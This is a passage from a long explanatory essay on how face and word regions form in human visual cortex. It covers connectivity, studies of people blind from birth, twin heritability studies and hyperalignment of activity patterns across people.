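The centre-to-periphery gradient can't explain everything about the human layout either. People look straight at both faces and words, yet the two have separate regions. In *An Eccentricity Gradient Reversal across High-Level Visual Cortex*, Daniel-Hertz, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied 27 people and found that a limb region next to the face regions responds to the periphery. Researchers had thought that this stretch of cortex favoured the centre. The team considers the region's tuning consistent with how people usually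 see limbs, so experience may alter the gradient as well as follow it.

### Connections that exist before reading

Reading, unlike recognising faces, requires a link between vision and language. If one part of the visual cortex already has strong connections to the language areas, it would be a good place for a word region to form.

Researchers tested this idea by scanning children at about five and again at eight. Fourteen of the children could not read at the first scan, and all fourteen had a word region by the second. In the earlier scans, the same spot had responded no more to letters than to faces or invented letters. The nearby face region on the left already responded most to faces at that age.

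Eleven of these children also had usable diffusion scans from age five. Diffusion MRI estimates the routes of nerve fibres from how water moves along them. This gives every voxel a "connectivity fingerprint", a list of how strongly it seems to connect to each other part of the brain. For each child, the researchers fitted a model to the other ten that related their fingerprints at five to their word responses at eight, then used it to predict that child's word responses. The predicted and actual maps had an average correlation of 0.47 (on Fisher's z scale, which stretches high correlations slightly). Predictions from the other children's word maps reached only 0.26, so a child's own connections before learning to read were a better guide than a group map of children who could already read.

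The predicted word region was on average 1.3 millimetres from the real one, measured from each predicted point to the nearest point of the real region, with overlapping points counted as zero. This figure is therefore not comparable to the roughly one-centimetre accuracy of a standard template. Still, the region's position seems to depend more closely on its connections than on its coordinates in the skull.

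Five-year-olds have seen plenty of print, even if they can't read it, so Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, studied 40 babies within a week of birth, along with 40 adults. They measured how closely the activity of different brain regions rose and fell together at rest. In both groups, the language regions had stronger links with the site of the word region than with the sites of the face or place regions. In newborns, the links with the word region's site were also stronger than those with nearby object regions for the two classic language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's, but not for the language network as a whole. Newborns have no word region yet, so Li and colleagues took its likely area from adult maps. They could show that this general area has these links at birth, but they couldn't identify the exact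 spot where any one baby would later recognise words.

The links also change as children learn to read. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill in the First Months* (2026) found stronger connectivity with the emerging word region in beginning readers than in pre-readers. It did not find the expected link between the word region and the frontal language area in either group. Early connections may therefore favor one spot for the word region before they form a working reading circuit.

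These are correlations, and some molecular difference in the tissue could determine both the connections and the later preference. There is better evidence from ferrets that input can change what cortex does. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the animals' eyes to the auditory cortex, which then developed many properties of visual cortex. But auditory cortex gets its main input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, whereas the word region gets most of its input from other parts of cortex.

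The visual and connectivity explanations fit together well. Op de Beeck, Pillet and Ritchie argue in *Factors determining where category-selective areas emerge in visual cortex* that a new region forms where several conditions are met, including an existing preference for the category's visual properties. For words, the best site would be cortex that receives detail from the centre of gaze, responds to the shapes of letters and connects to language areas. Recognising faces requires the same kind of detail but depends little on the link to language, which may be why the face and word regions lie side by side.

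### Gradients in the tissue

Cortex also varies in the size, number and layering of its cells, and some arrangements may suit some tasks better than others. The groove that marks the face regions follows a border in cell structure in infants as well as adults, so this border probably exists before much of the learning.

*Metabolic organization of macaque visual cortex reflects visual field topography* (2026) reports that staining for cytochrome oxidase, an enzyme that cells use to produce energy, changes gradually along the centre-to-periphery map in monkeys. In V1, adult-like staining is present at birth, but nobody has studied it in the higher visual areas of newborns, so years of looking at things with the centre of gaze could have produced the gradient there. Of the three explanations, this one has the least direct evidence that the tissue differences exist before the category regions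 develop.

### When the regions appear in infants

Face regions appear early, but how early depends on how strictly researchers define them. Abbasi and colleagues cite evidence that cortex distinguishes faces from places by five or six months in human infants and by one month in macaques. Arcaro and colleagues point out that these early areas respond just as strongly to objects as to faces, so they can't yet count as face regions. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* describes repeated scans of four infant macaques, two of them from ten days old. True face patches emerged gradually over the first five or six months.

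Human infants seem to develop selective regions sooner than that comparison suggests. Heather Kosakowski scanned awake babies with functional MRI and found regions for faces, places and bodies at two to nine months, according to the Vision Sciences Society's *The development of categorical object representations*. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (2024), which measured electrical activity through the scalp, found that responses to faces came first, followed by responses to limbs and corridors at six to eight months. Cars evoked a distinct pattern across the visual cortex by 12 to 15 months, though no single area responded selectively to them.

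A two-month-old has already spent many hours looking at faces, so even the earliest of these results could reflect either an innate preference or rapid learning. Learning could also explain the order in which categories appear, because babies see faces often and up close from the first day.

### People blind from birth

People blind from birth, who have never looked at a face, can still have a face region in the usual place, which suggests that its position does not depend only on gaze. *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity* (Ratan Murty et al., 2020) reports brain scans of blind people as they felt 3D-printed models of faces and other things. The study included 15 blind and 15 sighted people, who explored the models on a turntable, according to Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*. In individual blind participants, the outer part of the fusiform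 gyrus responded more strongly to faces, as it does in sighted people. The paper concludes that neither seeing faces nor input from the centre of gaze is necessary for this face selectivity to develop, and that long-range connections probably help to fix its location. Nancy Kanwisher, the senior author, told MIT News that vision probably does play a role in sighted people.

Blind people can also learn to recognise faces from sound, using devices that turn the layout of a picture into a sequence of tones. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, adults blind from birth had about 12 hours of training with cartoon faces. Their fusiform gyrus then responded more to these faces than to scrambled sounds or to words in a new alphabet they had practised for a similar time. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023) reports a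 similar result but can't exclude signals from higher areas as the source of the response.

The resemblance extends beyond faces. In 2017, van den Hurk and colleagues played sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects to 14 people blind from birth. The patterns of activity on the underside of their brains were similar enough to those of sighted people that a computer could use them to identify which category of picture a sighted person was seeing. This was also true of a subgroup born without eyes, so retinal activity cannot have arranged their categories. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* describes a comparable finding for touch, in which shoes and bottles evoked similar patterns in blind and sighted people.

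Studies of blind people seem at first to contradict this. In 2011, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that the left visual cortex of people blind from birth behaves much like a language area. It responds more to sentences than to control sounds with less linguistic content, and it is sensitive to word meaning and sentence structure. In 2017, her group found that the word region's usual site responded when ten blind people read Braille, but also responded more to spoken sentences with complicated grammar than to simpler ones. In sighted people, grammatical complexity made no such difference there. Without vision, the area seems to have become part of the language network instead of specialising in written words.

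Both sets of findings can be true, partly because they concern different places. Much of the takeover by language is in areas at the back of the brain that would normally process simple visual features, while the preserved category layout is on the underside. Connections could also explain both sets of findings. Scientific American's *Born Ready* mentions that the cortex that becomes the face region may receive signals from areas involved in social interaction. Those areas receive information about people through touch and voice as well as sight. The word region's site has links to language areas from birth, so spoken language may come to dominate its activity when no print arrives from the eyes. A single voxel can even show both a category preference and a response to language, because a stronger response to faces than to houses doesn't determine how strongly the voxel responds to sentences.

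The results from blind participants are harder to reconcile with those from monkeys that grew up without seeing faces. Blind people have at least touched faces and heard the voices of people they know. The monkeys could see, and the hands and objects they saw every day may have competed for cortex that would otherwise have responded to faces. Arcaro and colleagues tested the monkeys only with pictures, so they would have missed a face patch that responded to touch. According to Scientific American, the dispute is unlikely to end soon.

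### Where a fixed connection would end up

By birth or soon after, the brain has a rough map of the visual field, many of its long-range connections and probably some borders in cell structure. An axon could in principle follow the molecular cues that arrange these to reach, for example, the patch of visual cortex best connected to language areas. But the information there would depend on the person's experience. In a sighted reader, the patch would respond to written words. Srihasam and colleagues cite research in which the same cortex responds to faces in people who never learned to read. In Bedny's blind volunteers, it responded to the grammar of speech.

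The influences that fix the face region's position also can't distinguish one person from another, because a sister's face falls on the same part of the retina as a brother's, has the same general curves and engages the same social areas of the brain.

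## What twin studies show about genes and the brain's functional map

If genes help to set the visual-field maps, long-range connections and tissue borders that guide category regions, people with more similar genes should have more similar brain maps. Twin studies can test this. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time, so if identical twins have more similar brain maps than fraternal twins do, the extra similarity probably comes from their genes.

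### How the twin method works

Suppose researchers measure one number in each twin, such as how strongly a patch of cortex responds to faces. They calculate how closely the two twins' numbers correlate across all the identical pairs (r_MZ, for monozygotic) and across all the fraternal pairs (r_DZ, for dizygotic). The usual model splits the variance, a measure of how much people differ, into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share due to genes whose effects simply add together. C is the share due to surroundings that twins have in common, such as their home. E is the share due to whatever makes twins differ, and it includes errors of measurement. The model then gives

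r_MZ = A + C

r_DZ = ½A + C

The difference between the two correlations is half of A, so doubling it gives the heritability, written h². This is Falconer's formula:

h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

In a hypothetical example with correlations of 0.50 and 0.35, heritability would be 0.30. Shared surroundings would account for another 0.20, and E would be the remaining 0.50.

A brain map consists of thousands of numbers, so in many studies researchers correlate the two twins' maps location by location and test whether the average correlation is higher in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs. A higher correlation suggests that genes matter. But as Alvarez, Finlayson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Heritable functional architecture in human visual cortex*, putting such correlations into Falconer's formula doesn't give heritability in the ordinary sense.

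### What heritability leaves out

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that is statistically attributable to genetic differences. It doesn't measure how much genes contribute to building the trait. Genes direct the growth of ten fingers, but the heritability of finger number is low because many adults with fewer than ten lost the others in accidents. If genes wired a circuit identically in everyone, its heritability would be zero because there would be no differences to explain.

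The brain's functional map can be heritable without there being a gene for any category on it. Genes might affect how the cortex folds, how strongly two areas connect or what a child likes to look at, and any of these could shift a face region. The same caution applies when some people cite the heritability of human values as evidence that genes can act directly on learned concepts.

A hardwired pointer must work in everyone, so it would depend mostly on features of the map that everyone shares. Twin studies can't detect the genetic causes of those features. They can show whether genes influence the differences between people's maps, and whether those differences are in where the brain does something or in how it does it.

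### Faces, places and words

In 2007, Thad Polk and colleagues reported an early twin study in which pairs viewed faces, houses, strings of letters and chairs, with scrambled images as a baseline (Society for Neuroscience, *Twin Study Indicates Genetic Basis for Processing Faces, Places*, 2007). According to the review *What Twin Studies Tell Us About the Heritability of Brain Development*, 13 identical and 11 fraternal pairs judged whether each picture matched the one before.

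Identical twins had more similar patterns of brain activity than fraternal twins in response to faces and places, but not to chairs or pseudowords (invented words). MindBlog's *nature versus nurture in ventral visual* (2008) reprints the conclusion of Polk and colleagues that the cortex for recognising faces and places is partly innate, whereas the response to writing depends more on experience. The team conceded that genes might act indirectly, by making some people more sociable and so more likely to look at faces.

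Park, Park and Polk (2012), members of the same group, later studied only identical twins in *Investigating Unique Environmental Contributions to the Neural Representation of Written Words*. Differences within these pairs can't come from inherited genes, so they must come from separate experiences, chance events in development or measurement error. The study found larger differences for words and pseudowords than for strings of consonants or made-up letters, both in the word region and in left V1. Measurement error should affect all four kinds of stimulus about equally, so the twins' separate experience of reading is the more likely cause.

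In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Visual Word Form*, Pinel, Lalanne and colleagues (2014) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about words and faces. They scanned 16 identical and 13 fraternal twin pairs, all right-handed men. For each man, they averaged the response of the most active voxels within 12 millimetres of a region's usual centre, rather than comparing whole maps. Twins could therefore have the region in slightly different places and still count as alike.

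The strength of the response in the left word region correlated at 0.82 between identical twins and 0.41 between fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of about 0.80. Identical twins were about as similar to each other as one man was to himself in two runs. In the fusiform face region, responses did not correlate reliably even between identical twins.

Pinel and colleagues then applied Polk's method to their own scans and got much the same result. Identical twins had more similar maps for faces, and the difference for words was smaller and not statistically significant. The two studies therefore disagree mainly because they measured different things. Polk's method is sensitive to where the activity lies, while Pinel's measures how strong it is and is mostly unaffected by small shifts in position. In Pinel's examples, identical twins' face regions lie in similar places but differ in size,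 while their word regions are similar in size but lie in slightly different places.

Anatomy may explain some of Polk's result. Pinel and colleagues found that identical twins also have more similar grey matter, especially around the face regions and much less around the word region. Twins whose cortex folds the same way will have better-matched maps after alignment, even if genes have no separate effect on how the cortex responds to faces.

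Pinel and colleagues suggest that the word response is highly heritable because genes influence the connections between this part of the visual cortex and the language areas, which wouldn't require a gene for reading. In support of this, when twins were identical, one twin's response to words correlated at 0.52 with the other's response to speech in a left temporal language area. Fraternal twins showed no such correlation.

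With so few pairs, though, all these estimates are very uncertain. When Pinel and colleagues fitted the full three-part model to the response in the word region, they estimated that genes explained 23% of the variance and shared surroundings 52%, but the genetic share could have been anything from 0 to 85%. For the number of active voxels in the word region, Falconer's formula gave a heritability of 1.90, which is impossible because a share of the variance can't exceed 1. Applying the formula to their correlations for the right face region (0.22 and −0.29) also gives a value just over 1. The study is therefore weak evidence that the face response isn't heritable. Pinel and colleagues say that they may have had too few twins to detect an effect, and that genes common to everyone may fix much of the face system.

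### Hundreds of twins

Abbasi and colleagues used a much larger sample of 134 identical and 78 fraternal twin pairs from the Human Connectome Project. They estimated the genetic share of the variance separately for each voxel in the face, body and place regions. The genetic share averaged about 25% in the voxels where it was statistically significant.

That figure is probably too high for the regions as a whole, because the average leaves out every voxel that failed the test. Abbasi and colleagues also used a model that included only additive genetic effects (A) and unshared environment, including measurement error (E). If sharing a home made twins more alike, the model would have counted some of that similarity as genetic.

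Genetic influence was concentrated towards the rear and midline of the main fusiform face region, and towards the centre of the parahippocampal place area. Among the face regions, it was strong only in the fusiform and occipital ones, and weak in several others, including the one at the rear of the superior temporal sulcus. As a group, the face regions showed less genetic influence than the body or place regions. This would be unexpected if faces were the category under the tightest genetic control and heritability were a good measure of that control. But it is compatible with genes building the face system in much the same way in everyone.

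Chen and colleagues compared 121 identical and 75 fraternal twin pairs as part of their survey of the fusiform face regions. Their twins came from the same collection, so this is not an independent replication. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in their patterns of face preference across the two regions and in each region's resting connectivity with 12 large brain networks. Chen and colleagues used the same outline of each region for everyone. If a person's face region lay a few millimetres further forward, the pattern inside the outline would change, so the result could reflect the regions' position as well as their internal layout.

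Both studies checked whether anatomy could explain the similarity. Chen and colleagues found that patterns of cortical thickness and myelin, the fatty insulation around axons, were not reliably more similar in identical twins than in fraternal twins. Abbasi and colleagues examined a broader set of regions and found that identical twins did have more similar folding, thickness and myelin, but the voxels where structure was heritable were mostly not the ones where category preference was heritable. Identical twins' brains also needed more similar warping to fit the template, but this was true of voxels with and without a significant genetic effect.

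The overall shape of the brain therefore doesn't explain the results alone. Finer anatomy, such as the arrangement of cells or local wiring, could still be involved, but these scans can't show it. Fine anatomy would hardly be a confound, since it is one of the ways genes could shape the map.

### Maps of the visual field

The centre-to-periphery gradient is a leading candidate for what determines the location of the face and place regions. Abbasi and colleagues raised the possibility that inherited differences in this gradient cause some of the inherited differences in those regions. Alvarez and colleagues measured visual-field maps in visual areas V1, V2 and V3 in 19 identical and 14 fraternal twin pairs. The twins stared at a dot while a wedge and a ring of coloured pictures moved across the screen. For each spot of cortex, the researchers estimated the direction and distance from the centre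 of gaze at which it responds most strongly, and the size of the area it responds to.

The borders of all three areas overlapped more between identical twins than between fraternal twins. Alvarez and colleagues put the heritability of preferred direction at around 20% and that of area size at 11 to 19%. The heritability of distance, which is the centre-to-periphery gradient itself, was only 8 to 12%.

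Genes could still have a lot to do with the gradient despite this low figure. The distance maps correlated strongly in both kinds of twin, at 0.65 to 0.76, and fraternal twins were not reliably more alike than unrelated people. The identical twins' correlations were already close to those between maps of the same person on two different days, which left little room for a genetic effect to show. Newborn monkeys have the gradient too, so development probably builds it in much the same way in everyone. Heritability misses features that vary so little between people. The gradient also seems too uniform, at least in these early areas, to account for much of the inherited variation in the face and place regions.

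Anatomy is again a possible confound, because the researchers had to stretch each brain to fit a template. But the amount of stretching was uncorrelated between twins, so similar stretching is unlikely to have made the identical twins' maps look alike. Genetic tests also showed that five pairs who had described themselves as fraternal were probably identical, and Alvarez and colleagues reclassified them before the main analysis. In a study that relied on twins' own reports, misclassified pairs would make identical and fraternal twins look more alike than they are.

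### Twins watching films

Blocks of faces and houses test only a small part of what the cortex does, whereas films engage vision, hearing, language and social understanding at once. In *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity*, Gruskin, Vieira and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of 178 people aged 22 to 36, including 51 identical and 34 fraternal twin pairs, again from the Human Connectome Project. The volunteers watched short clips from independent and Hollywood films on two days, with mostly different clips each day.

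The researchers divided the cortex into 400 patches and took each patch's time course, the second-by-second record of its signal. They then correlated these time courses between every pair of people. Identical twins' time courses were 59% more similar than those of unrelated people of the same age and sex, and 24% more similar than those of fraternal twins.

To estimate heritability, the researchers fitted a model to the similarities between all the volunteers, with relatedness set at 1 for identical twins, 0.5 for other siblings and 0 for everyone else. Average heritability across the cortex was 0.064 on the first day and 0.068 on the second. The effect is small but very consistent, since it was statistically significant in 99% of the patches on both days and the same patches tended to have higher values each time.

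Heritability was much higher for connectivity profiles, which measure how closely the activity of each patch follows that of other patches during the films. It averaged 0.36 on the first day and 0.37 on the second. Gruskin and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to noise, because each point in a time course is a single measurement, whereas each connection in a profile summarises about 1,400. Profiles also draw on several areas, so they capture more of the differences between people. The same scans can therefore yield a heritability of 0.07 or 0.37, depending on what is measured.

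Two people may respond to a scene in the same way but at slightly different places in the cortex. Suppose activity at one spot in a woman's brain tracks the movements of the actors' faces. Her identical twin has the same response at the same spot, and a stranger has it five millimetres away. Comparing the three brains at fixed locations will make the twins look alike and the stranger look different, although all three have the same response.

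Gruskin and colleagues used hyperalignment to remove differences in layout. The method rotates each person's activity patterns into a common space so that patterns for the same event match. The researchers calculated each person's rotation from one day's scans and applied it to activity recorded during the other day's films. If twins' activity is alike partly because their layouts match, hyperalignment should increase similarity more between unrelated people than between twins, and the heritability estimate should fall.

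The rotations reduced the heritability of the time courses by 31 to 33% when they came from responses to films and by 25 to 30% when they came from connectivity at rest. About a third of that heritability therefore reflected *where* the cortex processes things. Part of the effect was very local, since a fitted curve indicated that rotating within patches a tenth of the size still removed nearly half as much heritability.

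The remaining two-thirds shouldn't be read as a measure of *how* twins process what they see, because the rotations worked only within patches of about ten square centimetres and couldn't correct for a response that lay across the border in the next patch. Gruskin and colleagues also cite evidence that eye movements are moderately heritable, so identical twins may have looked at the same parts of the screen. That would fit their finding that responses in the auditory cortex were less heritable than expected, since where people look doesn't change the sound that reaches them.

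The hyperalignment analysis treated each point on the cortex separately, and heritability before alignment averaged only about 0.023. Layout accounted for a third of that heritability, or less than 1% of all the variation in the signal, although much of that variation is noise rather than real differences between people.

Some inherited features of brain responses are unrelated to the content being processed. The team measured the neural timescale, roughly how long activity at a spot takes to fade. It was heritable, and accounting for it lowered the heritability of the time courses by 20 to 30% in parts of the temporal lobe that respond to speech. A gene that made activity fade more slowly would make relatives' responses more alike during any film, without encoding anything about the film's content.

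Heritability was over 50% higher for the slowest fluctuations, which take about a minute or longer. The increase was largest in areas that combine information over long periods. Gruskin and colleagues suggest that genes may have more influence on how people process stories and social situations than on how they process movement or sound, but they call for experiments that vary these features directly. An inherited tendency to stay attentive might produce the same result.

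### Shared surroundings and noise

Falconer's formula assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more similarly, or if the twins spend more time together, the formula will count some of the resulting similarity as genetic. Alvarez and colleagues asked their volunteers whether they had dressed alike as children and shared classes and friends, but a questionnaire can't establish what two children looked at for years. Genes can also lead identical twins to seek out similar experiences. The formula counts the resulting similarity as genetic too, though in this case genes are part of the cause.

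Identical twins are sometimes no more alike than fraternal twins, which is evidence against a genetic influence. In V1, more cortex serves the areas to the left and right of the centre of gaze than those above and below it, and more serves the area below than the area above. *Cortical magnification in human visual cortex parallels task performance* reports that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in the first imbalance but not in the second. The environment may have more influence on the second imbalance. That imbalance is also harder to measure because it relies on half as much data, but noise alone would have weakened the correlations in both kinds of twin, and they were positive in both.

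Noise usually lowers heritability estimates, because random error counts towards E. In small samples it can also push an estimate far too high or too low, as it did for Pinel and colleagues. Even the better estimates vary with the task and the method. In *Heritability of cognitive and emotion processing during functional MRI*, Park, Chilver and colleagues (2024) studied up to 226 Australian twins and found heritabilities of 23 to 34% for networks involved in attention, memory and the processing of emotional faces. They cite earlier studies of working memory that reported heritabilities from 34% to about 80%.

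Identical twins provide a more direct test of how closely a genome determines the map. In *Inferring the heritability of large-scale functional networks*, Ribeiro, dos Santos and colleagues (2021) used resting scans of 380 people, taken on two days, and searched for the closest match to each person's connectivity. The best match was the same person's other scan 97.8% of the time. When the person's own scans were left out, the best match was the person's twin in 57.2% of searches for identical twins and 8.9% for fraternal twins. Guessing would almost never have succeeded, so genes clearly matter. Yet in more than 40% of the searches for identical twins, someone else in the sample was a closer match than the twin. Noise is unlikely to be the whole reason, since a person's own scans matched nearly every time.

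Even growth rules perfectly suited to one genome would therefore produce somewhat different brains in identical twins. An axon following those rules might reach the right region in both twins, because regions are large and their positions are fairly stable. It is harder to tell from heritability whether the pattern of activity there would be the same, because heritability is estimated only by comparing people with one another and doesn't show what any part of the pattern represents.

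## Different activity patterns with the same similarity structure

Two people's brains can respond to a dog with quite different patterns of activity and still hold the same knowledge about dogs. In both brains, the pattern for a dog may be similar to the pattern for a cat and unlike the pattern for a hammer, even if different voxels or neurons are active. Comparing the two brains' activity spot by spot misses this agreement. A hardwired pointer could miss it too, because its connections have to end at particular neurons.

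### Patterns as points in a space

Measuring the response to a dog in 1,000 voxels gives a list of 1,000 numbers. This list is a vector, which marks a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. Each voxel or neuron contributes one dimension (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013, *Representational geometry*). With only two voxels, the point could be plotted on graph paper, with one voxel's activity on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis.

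The *representational geometry* is the set of distances or similarities between all the points. Twenty pictures make 190 pairs, so the geometry of one person's responses to them is a table of 190 numbers. In representational similarity analysis, researchers correlate these tables between people. They don't need to match voxels between brains, because each number in a table corresponds to a pair of pictures.

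In the example below, each brain has two neurons. The numbers give their activity relative to baseline, so a negative number means less activity than usual. Both brains have the same readout, with a weight of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second.

| Thing seen | Code in brain A | Code in brain B | Readout's sum in A | Readout's sum in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
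| Cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Hammer | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 |

All six patterns have a length of 1, so we can find the similarity of two patterns by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. Similarity ranges from 1 for identical patterns to −1 for opposite ones. In brain A, the similarity of dog and cat is (1 × 0.8) + (0 × 0.6) = 0.8. In brain B it is (0 × −0.6) + (1 × 0.8), which is also 0.8. In both brains, cat and hammer have a similarity of 0.6, and dog and hammer have a similarity of 0. The two geometries are identical because brain B's points are brain A's points turned by 90 degrees.

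If the readout's threshold is 0.5, it is a crude animal detector in brain A, responding to the dog and the cat but not to the hammer. In brain B it responds to none of them. Brain B distinguishes the three things just as well, since a readout with weights (0, 1) would give 1, 0.8 and 0 there. The weights only have to rotate by the same angle as the code. Genes could set the weights in advance only if that angle were the same in everyone, or if it depended on something else that genes control.

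With two neurons, activity patterns that have the same geometry can differ by only one angle of rotation, apart from mirror images. With n neurons or voxels, they can differ by n(n − 1)/2 independent angles, which is 499,500 for 1,000 voxels. Brains with the same geometry could therefore differ in a very large number of ways.

### How hyperalignment works

Hyperalignment tests whether real brains are related in this way. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) describe the method and about a decade of results from it in *Hyperalignment*.

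The method starts with volunteers watching the same film in the scanner. Each person's responses go into a table with a row for every time point and a column for every voxel, so row 500 of every table records the same moment of the film. Films work well because their faces, movement, speech and stories evoke a wide range of brain states. Rotations calculated from an experiment with only a few kinds of picture may work for that experiment but don't work well for others.

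The next step is to find a rotation for each person. If Bᵢ is the table for person i, Rᵢ that person's rotation and M the average of everyone's rotated tables, the aim is to make

‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖

as small as possible, added up over all the volunteers. The double bars stand for the overall distance between two tables, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared differences between their entries. This is called a Procrustes problem. The rotation may include a mirror reflection, but it can't stretch or squeeze anything, so every distance between one person's patterns stays the same. The average depends on the rotations and the rotations depend on the average, so the software works in rounds, aligning each new person to the mean of those it has already aligned.

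In the two-neuron example, the solution for brain B is to turn (x, y) into (y, −x). This moves brain B's dog from (0, 1) to (1, 0), its cat to (0.8, 0.6) and its hammer to (0, 1), which are their positions in brain A.

The last step is to test the rotation on data that was not used to find it. Suppose both people now see a wolf, which evokes (0.96, 0.28) in brain A and (−0.28, 0.96) in brain B. The rotation turns the second pattern into (0.96, 0.28), so it works for an animal it was not fitted to. A good match on the fitted data alone is weak evidence, because a rotation of several hundred voxels has so many free angles that it can make even random noise match fairly well. Haxby and colleagues therefore fit the rotations to one part of a film and test them on another part, or on a separate experiment.

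A single rotation of the whole cortex could mix voxels from the front of the brain with voxels from the back. To prevent this, Haxby's group first matches the brains' anatomy, then calculates rotations within small overlapping patches called searchlights and combines them. Each point in the aligned data is a weighted sum of voxels that were close together in the person's brain. The method relies on people processing the same things in roughly the same places, and corrects for local differences in layout.

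### How much the rotations improve the match

One test uses brain activity to identify which few seconds of a film a person was watching. A computer compares the person's pattern in a small patch of cortex with the other volunteers' patterns for more than a thousand segments of the film. Random guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time. The table gives average results across the cortex when Haxby and colleagues matched people by anatomy alone, by their responses to the film, or by connectivity (which areas are active together).

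| Agreement between people | Anatomy alone | Aligned by film responses | Aligned by connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments identified correctly | 1.0% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| Correlation of local geometry | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Correlation of connectivity profiles | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The 1.0% accuracy is relevant to hardwired pointers because the computer learned what each segment looks like in other people's brains and applied this to a new brain without any adjustment. A gene-specified readout would be in much the same position, because natural selection would have tuned its weights in the brains of ancestors. The computer was wrong 99 times out of 100, although it still did at least ten times better than chance, so the patterns of different people have something in common even before rotation.

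That comparison is harsh in one respect, because the computer had to choose among more than a thousand moments of one film, using a noisy signal from a small patch, whereas a readout for the sister would only have to distinguish her from other people and things. The difficulty of the computer's task also makes 13.7% a better result than it sounds. Accuracy was higher in larger regions. For still pictures of faces, animals and objects, classifiers trained on other people's aligned data did at least as well as those trained on the person's own data, because there was so much more data from other people.

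The correlation in local geometry rose above 0.21 because the searchlights overlap, which lets information move across the borders of a patch. Rotating the voxels inside one fixed region would have left the correlation unchanged, because a rotation doesn't change distances. Suppose that in most people a certain patch distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes, but in one woman the voxels that do so lie just outside it. Her geometry for that patch will look unusual until the alignment brings those voxels in. Some of the apparent difference in geometry between people therefore comes from where the relevant voxels are located.

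The rotations can also predict the layout of a person's category-selective regions, which differs between people. The researchers used rotations calculated from responses to a film to project other people's face-localizer results into a new person's brain. In several areas, including the rear underside of the temporal lobe, the predicted map of face preference correlated at more than 0.80 with the map from that person's own localizer.

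Face preference is only a small part of what this cortex does, however. Haxby and colleagues found that 35 dimensions were enough to capture the information in the underside of the temporal lobe that distinguished moments of an hour-long film. These dimensions accounted for 58% of the variance in the responses, while the difference between faces and objects accounted for 7%. An axon that could reach the face region in every brain would still have nothing to guide it to most of the remaining variation.

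### Why matching the anatomy does so poorly

Anatomical alignment lines up the folds of the cortex, but this is not enough to match voxels by function, because the location of a given function relative to the folds varies between people. For category-selective regions, it varies by about a centimetre. Fine patterns change from one voxel to the next, so an error of even a few millimetres pairs a voxel in one brain with a voxel in another that responds differently.

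Haxby and colleagues show how much detail anatomical alignment loses. After anatomical alignment, a spot in one person's brain correlates almost as well with the neighbours of the matching spot in another person's brain as with the matching spot itself. After hyperalignment, the correlation with the matching spot is much higher, and it falls steeply even at the next spot, about 3 millimetres away. People therefore have matching fine detail, but aligning their brains' folds doesn't put it in the same place.

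Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, measured how far this agreement extends into fine detail. They used brain scans, with voxels 1.8 millimetres wide, of eight people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes. They broke the responses down into dimensions, each a weighted mixture of voxels, and ranked the dimensions by how much of the variation each explained. The first few dimensions capture the largest differences between responses to different pictures, and later ones capture increasingly fine distinctions.

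Gauthaman and colleagues compared eight people using 766 photographs that all of them had seen at least twice. When the researchers aligned the brains by anatomy alone, they could detect shared variation only in about the first ten dimensions. When they fitted rotations to each person, they detected it in more than a hundred, and they expect that more shared pictures would reveal still more. The first ten dimensions were broad gradients across the cortex, while the higher ones varied over shorter distances. So the broad layout is similar across people, but most of the finer distinctions are arranged differently in each brain. Some variation in the higher dimensions was specific to each person, and the researchers don't yet know whether it reflects real differences in how people see.

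This result also affects how to interpret the correlations between people's geometries. Gauthaman and colleagues found that the single number produced by representational similarity analysis depends in practice on only a handful of the largest dimensions. Two people's geometries could correlate strongly because both brains separate animals from buildings, even if one brain represents two particular dogs as more similar than the other does.

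Haxby and colleagues found matching fine detail in every area they tested, including parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex, but the count of shared dimensions comes from visual areas. In a frontal region that Gauthaman and colleagues used for comparison, the variation linked to the photographs was about a tenth as large, and the agreement between people was much less reliable. The researchers had expected a weaker signal there because the region isn't visual, so the result leaves open how many dimensions people share for more abstract knowledge.

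Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion (2026) write in *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding* that differences between individuals still limit brain activity decoders meant to work for everyone. Their method tries to match people's responses without departing too far from the anatomy.

### Aligning people who saw different things

Fitting a Procrustes rotation requires pairs of patterns, one from each person, for the same stimulus. If Anna watches a comedy and Ben watches a documentary, row 500 of her table is unrelated to row 500 of his, so making them match would be pointless.

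Connectivity can provide the pairs instead. Each row of the table then records how closely each voxel's activity in a patch follows that of one target area elsewhere in the brain. Every brain has the same target areas, so the volunteers can watch different films or rest. With these rotations, researchers identified film segments nearly as well as with rotations based on the film itself (see the earlier table). But researchers choose the targets by their anatomical position, so this version works only because brains are similar on a large scale.

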